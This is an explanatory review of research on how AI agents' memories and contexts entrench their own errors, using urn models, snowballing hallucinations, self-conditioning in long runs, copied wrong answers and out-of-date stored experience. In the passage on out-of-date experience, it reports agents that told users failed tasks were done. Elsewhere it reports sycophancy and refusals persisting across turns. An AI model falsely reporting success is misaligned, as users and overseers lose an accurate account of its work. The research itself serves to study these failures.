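When an agent reads several notes and sides with the majority, the effect is similar to raising shares to a power. Suppose that before each task an agent picks three notes at random from its memory, each favouring either the red or the black diagnosis. It follows the majority with probability $p$ and otherwise goes against it, then stores a note with its choice. Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski proposed this rule in 1994 for customers who ask three earlier buyers what they bought, and Franchini and Balzan analyse it in full.

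If a share $x$ of the notes is red, all three notes are red with probability $x^3$ and exactly two are with probability $3x^2(1-x)$. The chance of a red majority is therefore $3x^2 - 2x^3$, and the urn function is

$$f(x) = (1-p) + (2p-1)(3x^2 - 2x^3)$$

At 60% red, a red majority comes up 64.8% of the time, so taking a majority exaggerates the lead. Disagreeing with it some of the time works the other way. The slope at one half is $\tfrac{3}{2}(2p-1)$, which passes 1 at $p = 5/6$. An agent that goes against its notes more than one time in six always drifts back to an even split. Above 5/6 the even split is repelling, and there are two attracting shares on either side of it:

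$$x = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 \pm \sqrt{\frac{6p-5}{2p-1}}\right)$$

For $p = 0.9$, one diagnosis ends up in about 85% of the notes and the other in about 15%, and nothing about the diagnoses determines which one dominates. Because the less common diagnosis never disappears, seeing both in the notes doesn't show that the agent has avoided lock-in.

Whether the memory locks in depends as much on how many notes the agent reads as on how much it trusts them. If the agent reads just one, the urn function is a straight line with slope $2p - 1$, and the memory never locks in for any $p$ below 1. With five notes, the threshold for $p$ falls from 0.83 to about 0.77. With a very large number, any $p$ above one half is enough for lock-in. Reading more of its own notes makes this agent more likely to get stuck, because a bigger sample identifies the leading colour more reliably and the lead contains no information.

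Being below the threshold is a weaker reassurance than it sounds. At $p = 0.8$ the only equilibrium is the even split. But the slope there is 0.9, so the drift towards it is weak. Franchini and Balzan give a formula for how much a large urn has to grow to move from share $a$ to share $b$ when it follows the drift:

$$\frac{n_b}{n_a} = \exp\int_a^b \frac{dx}{f(x) - x}$$

For a move from 60% red to 55%, it is about 670. A memory of 30 notes would need about 20,000, so the gap between replicate runs would hardly narrow over a few hundred tasks.

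The formula ignores chance, which matters a great deal when the memory is small. Franchini and Balzan show that above the threshold, a memory that starts with a few notes can end at either attracting share, whatever those notes contain. As the number of starting notes grows, the chance of ending on the opposite side from where the memory started falls exponentially. If an agent inherits 1,000 notes from another team, those notes mostly determine the share it ends at.

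### Adding evidence about the truth

So far neither colour has been correct. To see when a memory can lock in an error, let $x$ be the share of right notes, so that the contaminated share is $1 - x$. With probability $w$ the agent follows the majority of three random notes. Otherwise it ignores them and looks at fresh evidence, which gives the right answer 80% of the time, independently on each task. It stores its answer either way. The urn function becomes

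$$f(x) = w\,(3x^2 - 2x^3) + 0.8\,(1-w)$$

The 80% and the values of $w$ below are illustrative, not measured from any real agent. Models of voting have long used the equation. *Digital herders and phase transition in a voting model* (2011) mixes independent voters with voters who copy the majority of $r$ earlier votes, and finds an abrupt change in behaviour only when $r$ is at least three. In *Information cascade on networks* (2015), once the fraction of copiers passes a threshold, the vote can settle with either most voters right or most voters wrong.

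Solving $f(x) = x$ gives the long-run shares. The last column applies the growth formula to a memory that starts out badly.

| Weight on the notes, $w$ | Attracting shares of right notes | Growth before a memory that is 11% right becomes half right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 2.3 times |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | about 7 times |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | about 10,000 times |
| 0.9 | 0.11 and 0.98 | never, on the average path |

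At $w = 0.9$, a repelling equilibrium at 0.41 separates the two attracting ones. If more than 41% of the notes in memory are right, the share tends to rise until nearly all of them are right. If fewer are right, it tends to fall to about one in nine. The equilibrium with mostly wrong notes first appears when $w$ reaches about 0.854, so in this example the agent avoids it by checking fresh evidence on at least 15% of its tasks.

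The table also shows why anyone would accept the risk. An agent that ignores its notes stays at 80% accuracy. One that follows them on four tasks out of five eventually reaches 96%, because the majority of three mostly correct notes is more reliable than a single look at the evidence. Memory can either raise accuracy or trap the agent, because it pushes the share further in whichever direction the evidence and the early notes point.

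I think the row for $w = 0.8$ is the most worrying in practice. There is no trap, but a memory of 50 notes that is 11% right needs about half a million notes before half of them are right. The curve of $f$ passes so close to the diagonal at around 30% that the share of right notes almost stops rising there. This counts as slow recovery under the definitions used for lock-in, but no operator would wait for it.

 

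Reading more notes makes things worse here as well. If $w$ stays at 0.8 but the agent takes the majority of five notes instead of three, a wrong attracting equilibrium appears at about 0.22, with a repelling one at about 0.36. If the agent follows the majority of its whole memory, a wrong attracting equilibrium exists for any $w$ above 0.375. Extra notes help only to the extent that they aren't copies of each other. If every note came from its own fresh look at the evidence, a majority of three would be right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%.

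A bad start can easily happen. Suppose the first three notes are all wrong and $w$ is 0.9. The agent's next answer has only an 8% chance of being right, because the agent must check the evidence and the evidence must be good. There is a 43% chance that the next ten notes are all wrong too. An agent that always checked the evidence would produce ten wrong notes in a row about once in ten million attempts.

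Escape gets harder as the memory fills. To raise the share of right notes from 0.11 to the tipping point at 0.41, someone would have to add about one right note for every two notes already in memory. A memory of 20 would need about ten more right notes, and a memory of 1,000 would need about 510.

All of this assumes that a fresh look is right more often than not. The shop's agent did check fresh evidence on each ticket, but that evidence was the query log, where a busy database shows up under either diagnosis. If a fresh look is right only 30% of the time and $w$ is 0.8, feedback makes the memory even less accurate than the fresh looks. The only equilibrium is at 7% correct, and every replicate run ends there.

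### Where pipelines depart from the urn

Modeling a memory as an urn requires four assumptions: the next note depends only on the share of each kind of note already stored, every note counts equally, nothing is ever deleted, and the rule linking those shares to the next note stays fixed. Franchini applies the urn model to growing memories, including ones that filter what goes in, but treats whether a particular system meets these conditions as a separate question. Most real pipelines break all four assumptions, and each break has different consequences.

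Language models respond to more than the share of each outcome in their context. In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) gave models of the GPT-3.5 generation repeating sequences of coin flips, such as heads, tails, tails. When the sequence was short, the models produced flips that looked random. Once it was long enough, they switched sharply to continuing the pattern. A third of the flips are heads in both cases, so the share of heads alone could not predict the switch. Those models are old, but newer ones are unlikely to be worse at noticing a pattern. In an agent's memory, a note's wording, its level of detail and whether it mentions a failed fix could also matter, apart from the share of notes that favor each option.

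Retrieval by similarity also makes an agent's memory behave more like many small urns, one for each kind of task, because an agent working on a payment fault mostly reads notes about payment faults. The $n$ that slows the drift is then the number of notes that could be retrieved for that kind of task. A store of 1,000 notes may contain only four about payments, so a fifth can still have a large effect. This makes errors about rare faults easier to correct but harder to avoid, since the first note on a rare fault is as influential as the first ball in Pólya's urn.

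Notes also don't count equally. A search may return the same well-matched note for task after task while hundreds of others go unread, and some agents write one conclusion into many notes. Pemantle describes an urn for this, first presented as a model of American primary elections, in which each draw adds a batch of balls of the drawn colour and the batch size changes over time. If every batch equals a tenth of what the urn already holds, the changes in a colour's share don't shrink as the urn grows. The share then always ends at 0 or 1, although the same drawing rule with constant batches, as in Pólya's urn, would let it settle at any value. In a memory that grows this way, late accidents can matter as much as early ones, at least until one of the competing conclusions is nearly gone.

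Deleting old entries changes the conclusion most. GitHub's agents start with the most recent memories, and an agent that reads only its latest notes has in effect deleted the rest. *Information cascade, Kirman's ant colony model, and kinetic Ising model* (2014) studies the voting model when copiers see only $r$ votes, and finds no true lock-in when $r$ is finite. The votes instead swing between a mostly right state and a mostly wrong one.

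The swings can be slow. If the agent with $w = 0.9$ reads its three latest notes instead of three random ones, it needs two right answers within three consecutive tasks to leave the wrong state. Each answer has an 8% chance of being right while most of the three notes are wrong. A wrong spell lasts about 90 tasks on average and a right spell about 1,300, so in the long run 92% of the agent's notes are right, whereas the agent that samples its whole memory could have stayed at 11%. Forgetting makes the error temporary instead of permanent, though a project with 50 tickets might fall entirely within a wrong spell. Lipowska and Lipowski use a similar remedy in their word-learning populations, where accumulated weights become almost impossible to shift. They occasionally replace an agent with a newcomer that has no history.

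The rule changes whenever a developer edits the instructions or moves to a new model. Even with the same model, $f$ may depend on the number of notes as well as the share that are right, since 30 agreeing notes can be more persuasive than three. The notes remain when the rule changes, so their current share becomes the new starting point. Suppose an upgrade makes the agent check fresh evidence on 20% of tasks instead of 10%. In the example, that removes the wrong equilibrium, but the upgraded agent still reads a memory in which only 11% of the notes are right, and its next answer has only a 19% chance of being right. An evaluation that started each model with an empty memory would not show this effect.

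## How a model's own errors breed more errors within one run

An urn model assumes a rule for how the notes already in memory affect the next one. Researchers have measured that effect most closely within a single run, where a model's earlier words stay in the context as it writes the next ones.

### Explaining an answer already given

In 2023, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not a prime number because 13 × 745 = 9,677. But 9,677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9,685. Asked in a separate session whether 13 divides 9,677, GPT-4 correctly said that it does not. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) calls this pattern snowballing. A model states something false and then adds further false claims to support it, although it can recognise those claims as false when it sees them alone.

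"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" uses three sets of 500 yes/no questions, about whether a number is prime, whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a chain of flights connects two cities. To support a wrong answer, a model has to make a specific false claim, for example about a factor, a senator or a flight. When each model was asked about its own false claims in a new session, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as false and GPT-4 identified 87%.

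GPT-4 answered only 17% of the original questions correctly, compared with 40% for the weaker ChatGPT. These figures are hard to interpret because every question in a set had the same correct answer, so a model that leaned towards "yes" or "no" could score very high or very low. The recognition rates are more informative because they compare what a model wrote to support an answer with what it wrote when it had no answer to support.

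Zhang and colleagues attribute snowballing to the models answering before they had worked the problem out. More than 95% of responses began with "yes" or "no", but the questions required more steps of calculation than a model can carry out while producing one token. The first word was therefore partly a guess, and the explanation had to fit it. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question made the models write out their working before answering. Errors disappeared on the senator questions and fell to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. Even then, a false step in the working could lead to others. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a claim that it could reject when asked about it separately.

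### A running sum

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge and is difficult only because of its length. The context begins with a dictionary that assigns five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user supplies one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total.

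All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven open models in the first experiment, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with an independent 99% chance of getting each turn right would take 69 turns to reach that point. The researchers also scored each turn by whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, so one wrong total did not make all later turns count as wrong. Accuracy on this measure still fell as the runs went on.

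A model may lose accuracy over a run because models often do worse with a longer context, whatever it contains, or because its earlier errors lead to new ones. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues wrote the model's earlier replies for it, made a chosen share of the totals wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history is entirely correct, any loss of accuracy since turn 1 comes from length. Any further loss when the history contains errors is self-conditioning, the rise in a model's error rate caused by its own earlier errors in its context.

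Both length and planted errors reduced accuracy. Larger models handled length better, and three very large ones (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But even these models became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets models learn from examples. Training rewards a model for predicting the text most likely to come next. If the context contains three questions with correct answers, a correct fourth answer is the most likely continuation, which is why examples help. A long list of wrong totals likewise makes another wrong total more likely. Larger models are better at picking up regularities in their context, which would explain why their size did not protect them from self-conditioning.

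The experiment comes close to measuring an urn function, because it gives the chance of an error at turn 100 for each share of earlier errors. That chance rises with the share, but lock-in would also require a repelling equilibrium between a low error rate and a high one, which a fall in accuracy alone does not establish.

Real agents' failures often look similar. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated, looking for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake. They estimate that agents did this in 48% of failed runs in ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based world), 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 20% in GAIA (research questions that need tools). They warn that judging individual steps in these tasks is subjective. An agent may also repeat a failed action because it can't find a better one, in which case deleting the record of the first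 attempt would not help.

### Shorter histories, self-checks and thinking

As their simplest remedy, Sinha and colleagues showed the model only its most recent turns. The smaller the window, the longer Gemma3-12B kept its total correct. The task suits this remedy unusually well because the latest total is all the model needs from earlier turns. An agent that had to remember an instruction from the first turn would lose it once that turn left the window.

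Asking models to check themselves worked less well. Before each new word, the prompt told the model to verify its last total and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. This helped the Gemma3 models in early turns, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models with thinking hardly improved. They often failed at the check, sometimes by making arithmetic mistakes when recalculating.

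Thinking without any such prompt had a much larger effect. A thinking model writes out its reasoning before it replies, and its developers train it with rewards for getting tasks right. With thinking on, Qwen3's accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same regardless of the share of planted errors, even when every earlier total was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues propose two reasons why reasoning models do not self-condition. Training may have weakened the models' habit of continuing text in the most likely way, or the models may approach each turn afresh because the pipeline deletes their working from earlier turns. In the working the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. Ordinary models prompted to write out their steps still self-condition, which seems to favour the first reason. But the researchers had left these models' old steps in the context, because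 the models stopped writing steps when the old ones were removed. The two groups therefore differed both in their training and in whether their earlier working stayed in context.

If deleting old reasoning protected Qwen3, applications that send that reasoning back to the model, as those built on recent Claude models do, don't have that protection.

### A wrong total that stays wrong

The scoring in the running-sum task deliberately excludes errors carried over from earlier steps. If a model writes 57 instead of 47 and then adds every later number correctly, its total will be ten too high for the rest of the run, although it has made only one mistake.

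Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, used a ledger task to test whether a model's error leads to more errors. Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, processed one record per message and wrote a count of the records so far. Without intervention, it never miscounted in 8,000 steps. Then, about 100 steps into each of 20 runs, Serval changed the count in one of the model's own replies to ten more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the count was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. When Serval put a reminder of the correct count before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the true value within two steps.

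This is the replacement test for lock-in, and the result is unusually clear. One edit changed the later outcome, and the change lasted for as long as Serval scored it. The model could still have found the correct count because every record was in the context, but nothing prompted it to recount them. Miscounts can also start without an edit. When Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in every run and rarely recovered, and 63% of all lines had a wrong count.

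An inherited error of this kind can occur without the model becoming less careful, so a thinking model could presumably make it too if it used the last total without checking it. The remedy is also different, because showing the model fewer old turns does not help if the latest one contains the wrong number. One accurate figure from outside the loop is enough to correct the count, at least while the pipeline keeps supplying it.

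### Longer streaks in larger models

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examines how model size affects the spread of errors in ordinary factual writing. Chakrabarti had models of several sizes write long answers, then checked whether each claim was supported. For the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported when it followed an unsupported claim as when it followed a supported one. For the 8-billion-weight model, the ratio was 1.71.

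Part of that rise is arithmetic, because the smallest model's next claim was unsupported 74% of the time even after a supported claim, which left little room for an increase. But the gap in percentage points also grew with model size. After an unsupported claim, the smallest model's rate was about 6 points higher, at about 80%, while the 8-billion-parameter model's rose from 29% to about 50%. Larger models make fewer errors, but their errors are more clustered.

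On one benchmark, the share of unsupported claims in Qwen3-32B's answers rose from 11% at the start to about 28% by the end, an increase of 153%. The smallest model's rate rose by only 14%, but it started at 63% and ended at about 72%, still far above Qwen3-32B's.

Streaks of errors can also form without any feedback. A model may be accurate about a politician's career but not her childhood, and so make several errors in a row when it reaches the childhood. Chakrabarti found that the effect remained in answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, so differences between whole topics don't explain it, but differences within an answer still could.

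An intervention provides better evidence. While a model wrote, a stronger model scored the tokens it was considering, and a program lowered the probability of those on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly. Doing this only between an unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. So something that happens after the first error makes the second more likely, and a program can reduce that effect. But some of the benefit may come from the stronger model's knowledge, since every change relies on its judgement.

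### Repeating the same wrong answer

The errors in the running-sum histories were all different, so a model could not simply copy one, though it can in many conversations. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, measured models' next answer after a conversation in which the user had asked the same question up to ten times and the assistant had given the same wrong answer each time. The user never said that the answer was wrong.

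Across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, such histories reduced accuracy by an average of 37% on problems about shapes and, after five wrong turns, by 36% on programming problems. In smaller open models, the loss grew almost steadily as the number of wrong turns rose from one to five.

Most of the new errors repeated the planted one. After ten wrong turns on four-option science questions, the planted option made up between 75% and 99% of the seven small models' wrong answers, compared with the third expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Gemma2-9B repeated the same answer in all 50 attempts at each question. Nam and colleagues had picked the planted options at random, so these were not errors that the models already tended to make. A model's accuracy on a question without the planted errors was only weakly related to its accuracy with them, so ability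 offered little protection.

The models were sometimes influenced more by earlier answers attributed to them than by the user's views. On 56 controversial claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to monitor their staff, they reversed their usual position in 28% of responses when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier answer, and in 18% when the user expressed it. When the opposite view appeared in neither form, they departed from their usual position less than 5% of the time.

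Training can reduce the effect. Nam and colleagues trained small models on questions whose context already contained wrong answers and rewarded them for correct ones. On a test about other people's beliefs, with three turns of wrong answers in the context, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 40% to 69%, compared with 48.5% after the same kind of training without planted errors. The gains did not reliably carry over to repeated attempts in which a model reads its own mistakes. A model that failed a problem may have been unable to solve it in the first place, in which case learning to ignore its wrong answer would not help it find the right one.

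### Where thinking stops protecting

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that thinking does not solve the whole problem, although the running-sum experiment might suggest it does. They gave 11 thinking models problems with one or two failed solutions in the context, told the models to check those solutions, and asked for a new one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 13 fairly hard problems from a 2025 high-school mathematics contest.

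| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4 | 61.5 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

The proprietary models lost little, while the open models lost a lot. Stating in the prompt that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. Even with that warning, the models' new attempts at a number puzzle were structurally more similar to the wrong draft than attempts they made without seeing it.

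Most of these drafts came from other models, but Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B revise its own answer repeatedly, with each answer serving as the draft for the next. Its accuracy declined over the rounds. When the same model instead made independent attempts and took the most common answer, accuracy rose with the number of attempts.

Thinking Qwen3 models were immune in one experiment and lost almost half their accuracy in the other, so neither size nor training can explain the conflict. The difference is probably in the task. In the running sum, earlier replies were bare numbers, and the models did not refer to them in their working. A draft addresses the same problem the model has to solve and contains reasoning it can follow. Thinking seems to protect a model when it reasons without relying on the earlier text, and much less when its reasoning starts from that text.

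Training explains some of the differences between models. When they correctly judged the draft to be wrong, the Nemotron models recovered much or all of their normal accuracy, while GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its own. Cheng and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it found an error in a draft. On problems from the 2024 contest, its accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still short of the 51.9% it reached without one. After training, it also made worse use of correct drafts.

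*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that whether thinking models recover from a detected mistake more often than ordinary ones also depends on the task. On tasks that reward step-by-step calculation, thinking models went on to reach a correct answer two to three times as often as ordinary models. On LogiQA2, which depends more on pattern matching, ordinary models recovered more often.

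### Loops

Thinking also gives a model far more of its own text to read before it answers. Sometimes the model starts to repeat itself and never stops. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted a response as looping if it contained the same run of 30 tokens at least 20 times.

How often a model loops depends strongly on temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters looped on 76% of its attempts at contest problems, and a 32-billion version looped on 37%. Small models trained to imitate a larger one looped much more than their teacher did, with 30% for one student and 4% for its teacher. Most models also looped more on harder problems.

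Pipis and colleagues reproduced the problem in small networks trained on paths through a graph. Suppose the training examples take the one useful step 70% of the time and go back to the start 30% of the time. If the network can't tell which of five possible steps is the useful one, the best it can do is give each a 14% probability. Going back is then the most likely single choice, so a program that always takes the most likely choice will go back every time, even though the examples usually moved forward.

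A second cause is recurring small errors. If a model gives the wrong option a slightly higher probability than the right one at one point, it tends to do so again at the next similar point. Repetition then reinforces itself, because the model gives a phrase a higher probability each time the phrase appears.

In one of the real loops, the researchers cut the text just before the final repetition began and had the larger teacher model continue from there. The teacher made progress without looping, so the earlier text had not made a loop inevitable, and the student's own weaknesses were part of the cause. Raising the temperature mostly stopped the loops, but the students' answers remained much longer than the teacher's, because randomness can break a repetition without helping the model find the useful next step.

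*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applied a similar test to ordinary reasoning errors. It returned to the last sound step before each error and sampled new continuations. On some problems every continuation failed, but on others some reached the correct answer, so some failures are due to chance. Because the new continuations began before the error, they don't measure how hard it is for a model to recover once the error is in the text.

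### Habits in a conversation

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tested whether hallucination, refusal and sycophancy persist in a conversation when the question changes each turn. They strung together questions on similar topics and recorded which replies showed each behavior, counting any wrong answer as hallucination and deferring to an answer the user suggests as sycophancy. They then compared turns that followed such a reply with turns that did not.

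The table's middle columns are averages over three open models. The last column comes from a check on Llama-3.1-8B in which the researchers kept the question the same and varied only what had happened in the previous turn.

| Behaviour and source of questions | Rate after a turn without it | Rate after a turn with it | Gap with the question held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 62% | 74% | 3 points |
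| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 32% | 44% | 3 points |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 33% | 90% | 17 points |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 30% | 89% | 5 points |
| Sycophancy, user is right | 23% | 55% | 20 points |
| Sycophancy, user is wrong | 11% | 25% | 13 points |

The gaps are much smaller in the last column, especially for refusals, which suggests that much of the apparent persistence came from the questions. A model that refuses one question about weapons probably would have refused the next one on that topic anyway. The comparison is imperfect because the check used one model and only questions to which that model had responded both ways. The check still found a real effect of history on sycophancy and a very small one on factual errors.

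Even the larger gaps would fade. If each turn depended only on the one before, a refusal's influence would shrink to about 58% of its previous size each turn, leaving less than 7% after five turns. Simhi and colleagues found that the second and third turns back also matter a little, so the actual decay is somewhat slower. Because this feedback settles at a single level, it is not lock-in. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed gaps of 2 to 14 points for hallucination, close to the open models' figures.

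The authors describe the persistence as a "geometric trap". A model represents each reply internally as a vector, and they measured the angle between the average vector for replies that show a behaviour and the average for replies that don't. The angle was between 34 and 67 degrees for refusals, and between 6 and 14 degrees for hallucinations. Behaviours with wider angles also persisted more, with a rank correlation of 0.78. However, when the authors shuffled the questions so that topics changed abruptly, most of the persistence disappeared while the angles stayed about the same, so a wide angle cannot be what causes the persistence.

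### When the model can see the results

People often put more money into a failing project because they chose it, a habit called escalation of commitment. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) repeated a classic experiment on this habit with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model played a finance executive who put $10 million into one of two company divisions. It then read five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions.

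After bad results, o4-mini gave an average of $4.65 million to the division it had chosen, compared with $5.18 million when a predecessor had made the first choice. So the model moved away from its own failed choice slightly more readily than from someone else's, whereas people tend to do the opposite.

Escalation did appear under other conditions. When two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials. When one had sole authority and the other only advised, they escalated in 46.2%. In a further version, the prompt described an executive who had championed a failing division for two decades, whose share options depended on it, and who was paying for a divorce and a child's education. The model gave that division 69% of the money. It had made no earlier choice in that version, and the history and selfish motives came from the prompt, so the result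 is better evidence about how a model plays a character than about its attachment to its own output.

The executive who changed course had five years of accounts in the context, while the models that Nam and colleagues tested had no sign that their answers were wrong. Models also often recover from errors when a task returns results at every step. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) reports that leading models controlling robots directly often recovered from a failed movement and completed the task. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), models played games whose rules they had to discover. In 119 successful games, they accepted 593 wrong conclusions about the rules and later corrected 451 of them. Counting only successful games makes correction look more common than it is, but the corrections show that a wrong belief in the context need not be permanent.

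Other recent tests are less encouraging. *SecondChance* (2026) started agents partway through a task, after an error that was known to be fixable. On two of its three task sets, the best of 12 models completed 54% of the repairs when given a plan to follow, and six completed fewer than 10%. Without a plan, nine of the 12 corrected nothing.

Thinking did not clearly help agents handle faults in their tools either. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compared thinking models with ordinary models from the same families on 450 matched trials. The thinking models noticed the fault 9 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10 points more often, but they recovered no more often. A new action helps only if it addresses the fault, which is unlikely when the model has not noticed the fault.

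Agent tasks also differ from the running-sum task because an error can persist outside the text. A wrong total exists only in the text, so deleting the text removes the error. If an agent has changed a customer's order to the wrong item, deleting the message leaves the order wrong and removes the agent's record of what it did. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports that such deletion does harm, and points out that earlier experiments had established self-conditioning with planted histories and no outside world.

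## How stored experience carries errors into later tasks

In most of the single-run experiments, an error lasted only as long as the context that contained it. But an agent with a memory repeatedly retrieves stored experience, acts, records the result and distills lessons from it, so an error can carry over into later tasks.

Wang and colleagues distinguish propagation from reproduction. In propagation, the agent retrieves a wrong item and acts on it, so deleting the item stops the error. In reproduction, as with the shop's second lesson, the agent infers the error again from a run that the first lesson influenced. Deleting the first lesson is then not enough, because the model can infer the error from the record of that run even when the first lesson is not in its context.

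### Agents copy the records they retrieve

How far an error spreads depends on how closely an agent follows what it retrieves. Xiong and colleagues measured this in three agents built on GPT-4o-mini: the health-records and network-attack agents described earlier, and one that reads the most similar past situation and then plans a car's path for the next three seconds. As the agents' memories filled up, the retrieved tasks became more similar to the new ones, and the agents' outputs became more similar to the stored outputs. The researchers call this experience-following.

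Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so this pattern alone doesn't prove copying. A replacement experiment on the driving agent gives better evidence. One version of the agent saw the paths it had stored, including errors. Another retrieved the same situations but saw the correct path for each. The difference in success between them shows how much the stored errors hurt performance. When the agent stored everything, this difference appeared immediately and grew during the run. When it stored only paths close to the correct ones, the difference disappeared, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own records than with the correct paths.

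The researchers also compared rules for what to store, starting each agent from the same small memory. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Outputs that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Outputs that match the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

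Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, though only barely for network attacks. The health-records agent that stored everything got 13% of its answers right, so more than four fifths of the 2,411 records it ended with must have been wrong. Storing only correct answers more than doubled the health-records agent's accuracy compared with storing nothing new. That rule stands in for a careful human reviewer, since an agent at work has no list of known answers to check against.

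Deleting records also helped, provided that the agent could reliably measure which ones led to poor results. One rule removed records that the agent had retrieved several times with poor average results. When the researchers judged results against the known answers, this rule raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a language model judged them, the same rule lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%. A simpler rule deleted records that the agent had rarely retrieved in recent use. Combined with the strict storage rule, it removed 60% to 83% of the records and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points.

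Under the strict rule, nearly all the records that the first deletion rule removed had passed a check against the known answer. The agent's new outputs resembled the other records but not these, even though the tasks looked alike. So a record can be correct and still be a bad example for the task the agent retrieves it for.

These memories diverged because their storage rules differed. The results show that stored errors spread and reduce performance. Lock-in also requires that the same rule could have led to either of two lasting outcomes, which the results do not show.

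### Experience that has gone out of date

A stored record can also become wrong before the agent uses it. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. One version of the calendar lists an event's participants under "attendees" and the other under "guests". Priority 1 is the highest in one version of the task list and the lowest in the other.

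An agent first completed a task on one version, then received a similar task, either on the same version or, without warning, on the other. For comparison, some agents did only the second task. The services accepted outdated requests without an error, as some real ones do, so an agent could receive the usual confirmation for an event that had no participants.

| What the documentation gave | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
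|---|---|---|---|
| A value's range but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Full details | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

Stored experience helped agents a great deal while it was valid, but once it was out of date, they did worse than they would have with none. Agents with outdated experience succeeded only 49% of the time even when the tool's definition, already in the context, listed the new fields or values.

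The main reason seems to be that experienced agents stopped checking the documentation. When the fields were listed only there, agents without experience searched it in every run before their first change to the service, while agents with experience searched it in at most 6% of runs, whether or not that experience was still valid. With full documentation, 347 of the 348 failed runs ended with the agent telling the user that the task was done. If an agent stored a record based on such a report, its memory would gain another apparent success for the outdated method.

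The harm grew with the amount of experience. With one earlier task in the conversation, 46% of runs succeeded after a change, compared with 33% with three earlier tasks and 26% with ten. So the number of agreeing records matters, not only their share. Out-of-date experience lowered the success rate by 53 percentage points when it was in the conversation, and still lowered it by 20 to 30 points when it was in a memory file, retrieved notes or a reusable script.

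Telling agents that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to consult the documentation worked almost perfectly when it appeared next to the request, but it barely helped if the documentation lacked the answer. Asking agents to read back the stored result and fix any mismatch was more dependable. It raised success to 91% with full documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation, but required more than twice the usual number of model calls.

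Many studies, including the running-sum experiment, give a model a history that the researchers wrote. Xu and colleagues also tested this shortcut. In one comparison, they replaced the agent's own first task with a hand-written one that showed the correct call for the old version, followed by a step that read back the result. Agents copied the checking step along with the call. They read back their next result in 84% of runs, compared with 30% after their own earlier task, and the measured harm from out-of-date experience fell from 54 points to 11.

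When the hand-written history left out the checking step, agents succeeded 58% of the time after a change, still more than the 46% for agents that had done the first task themselves. A planted history therefore gives the agent a way of working as well as a fact. If the researchers wrote the history with more care than the agent would have taken, the experiment will understate the harm.

### Lessons drawn from chance

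An agent with an accurate record can still draw the wrong lesson if it blames a sound decision for a bad result that was due to chance. *Lessons from Luck* isolates this mistake using 256 invented tasks, such as sending invoices, each with two tools. In a log of at least 180 past runs per tool, one tool had worked 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%.

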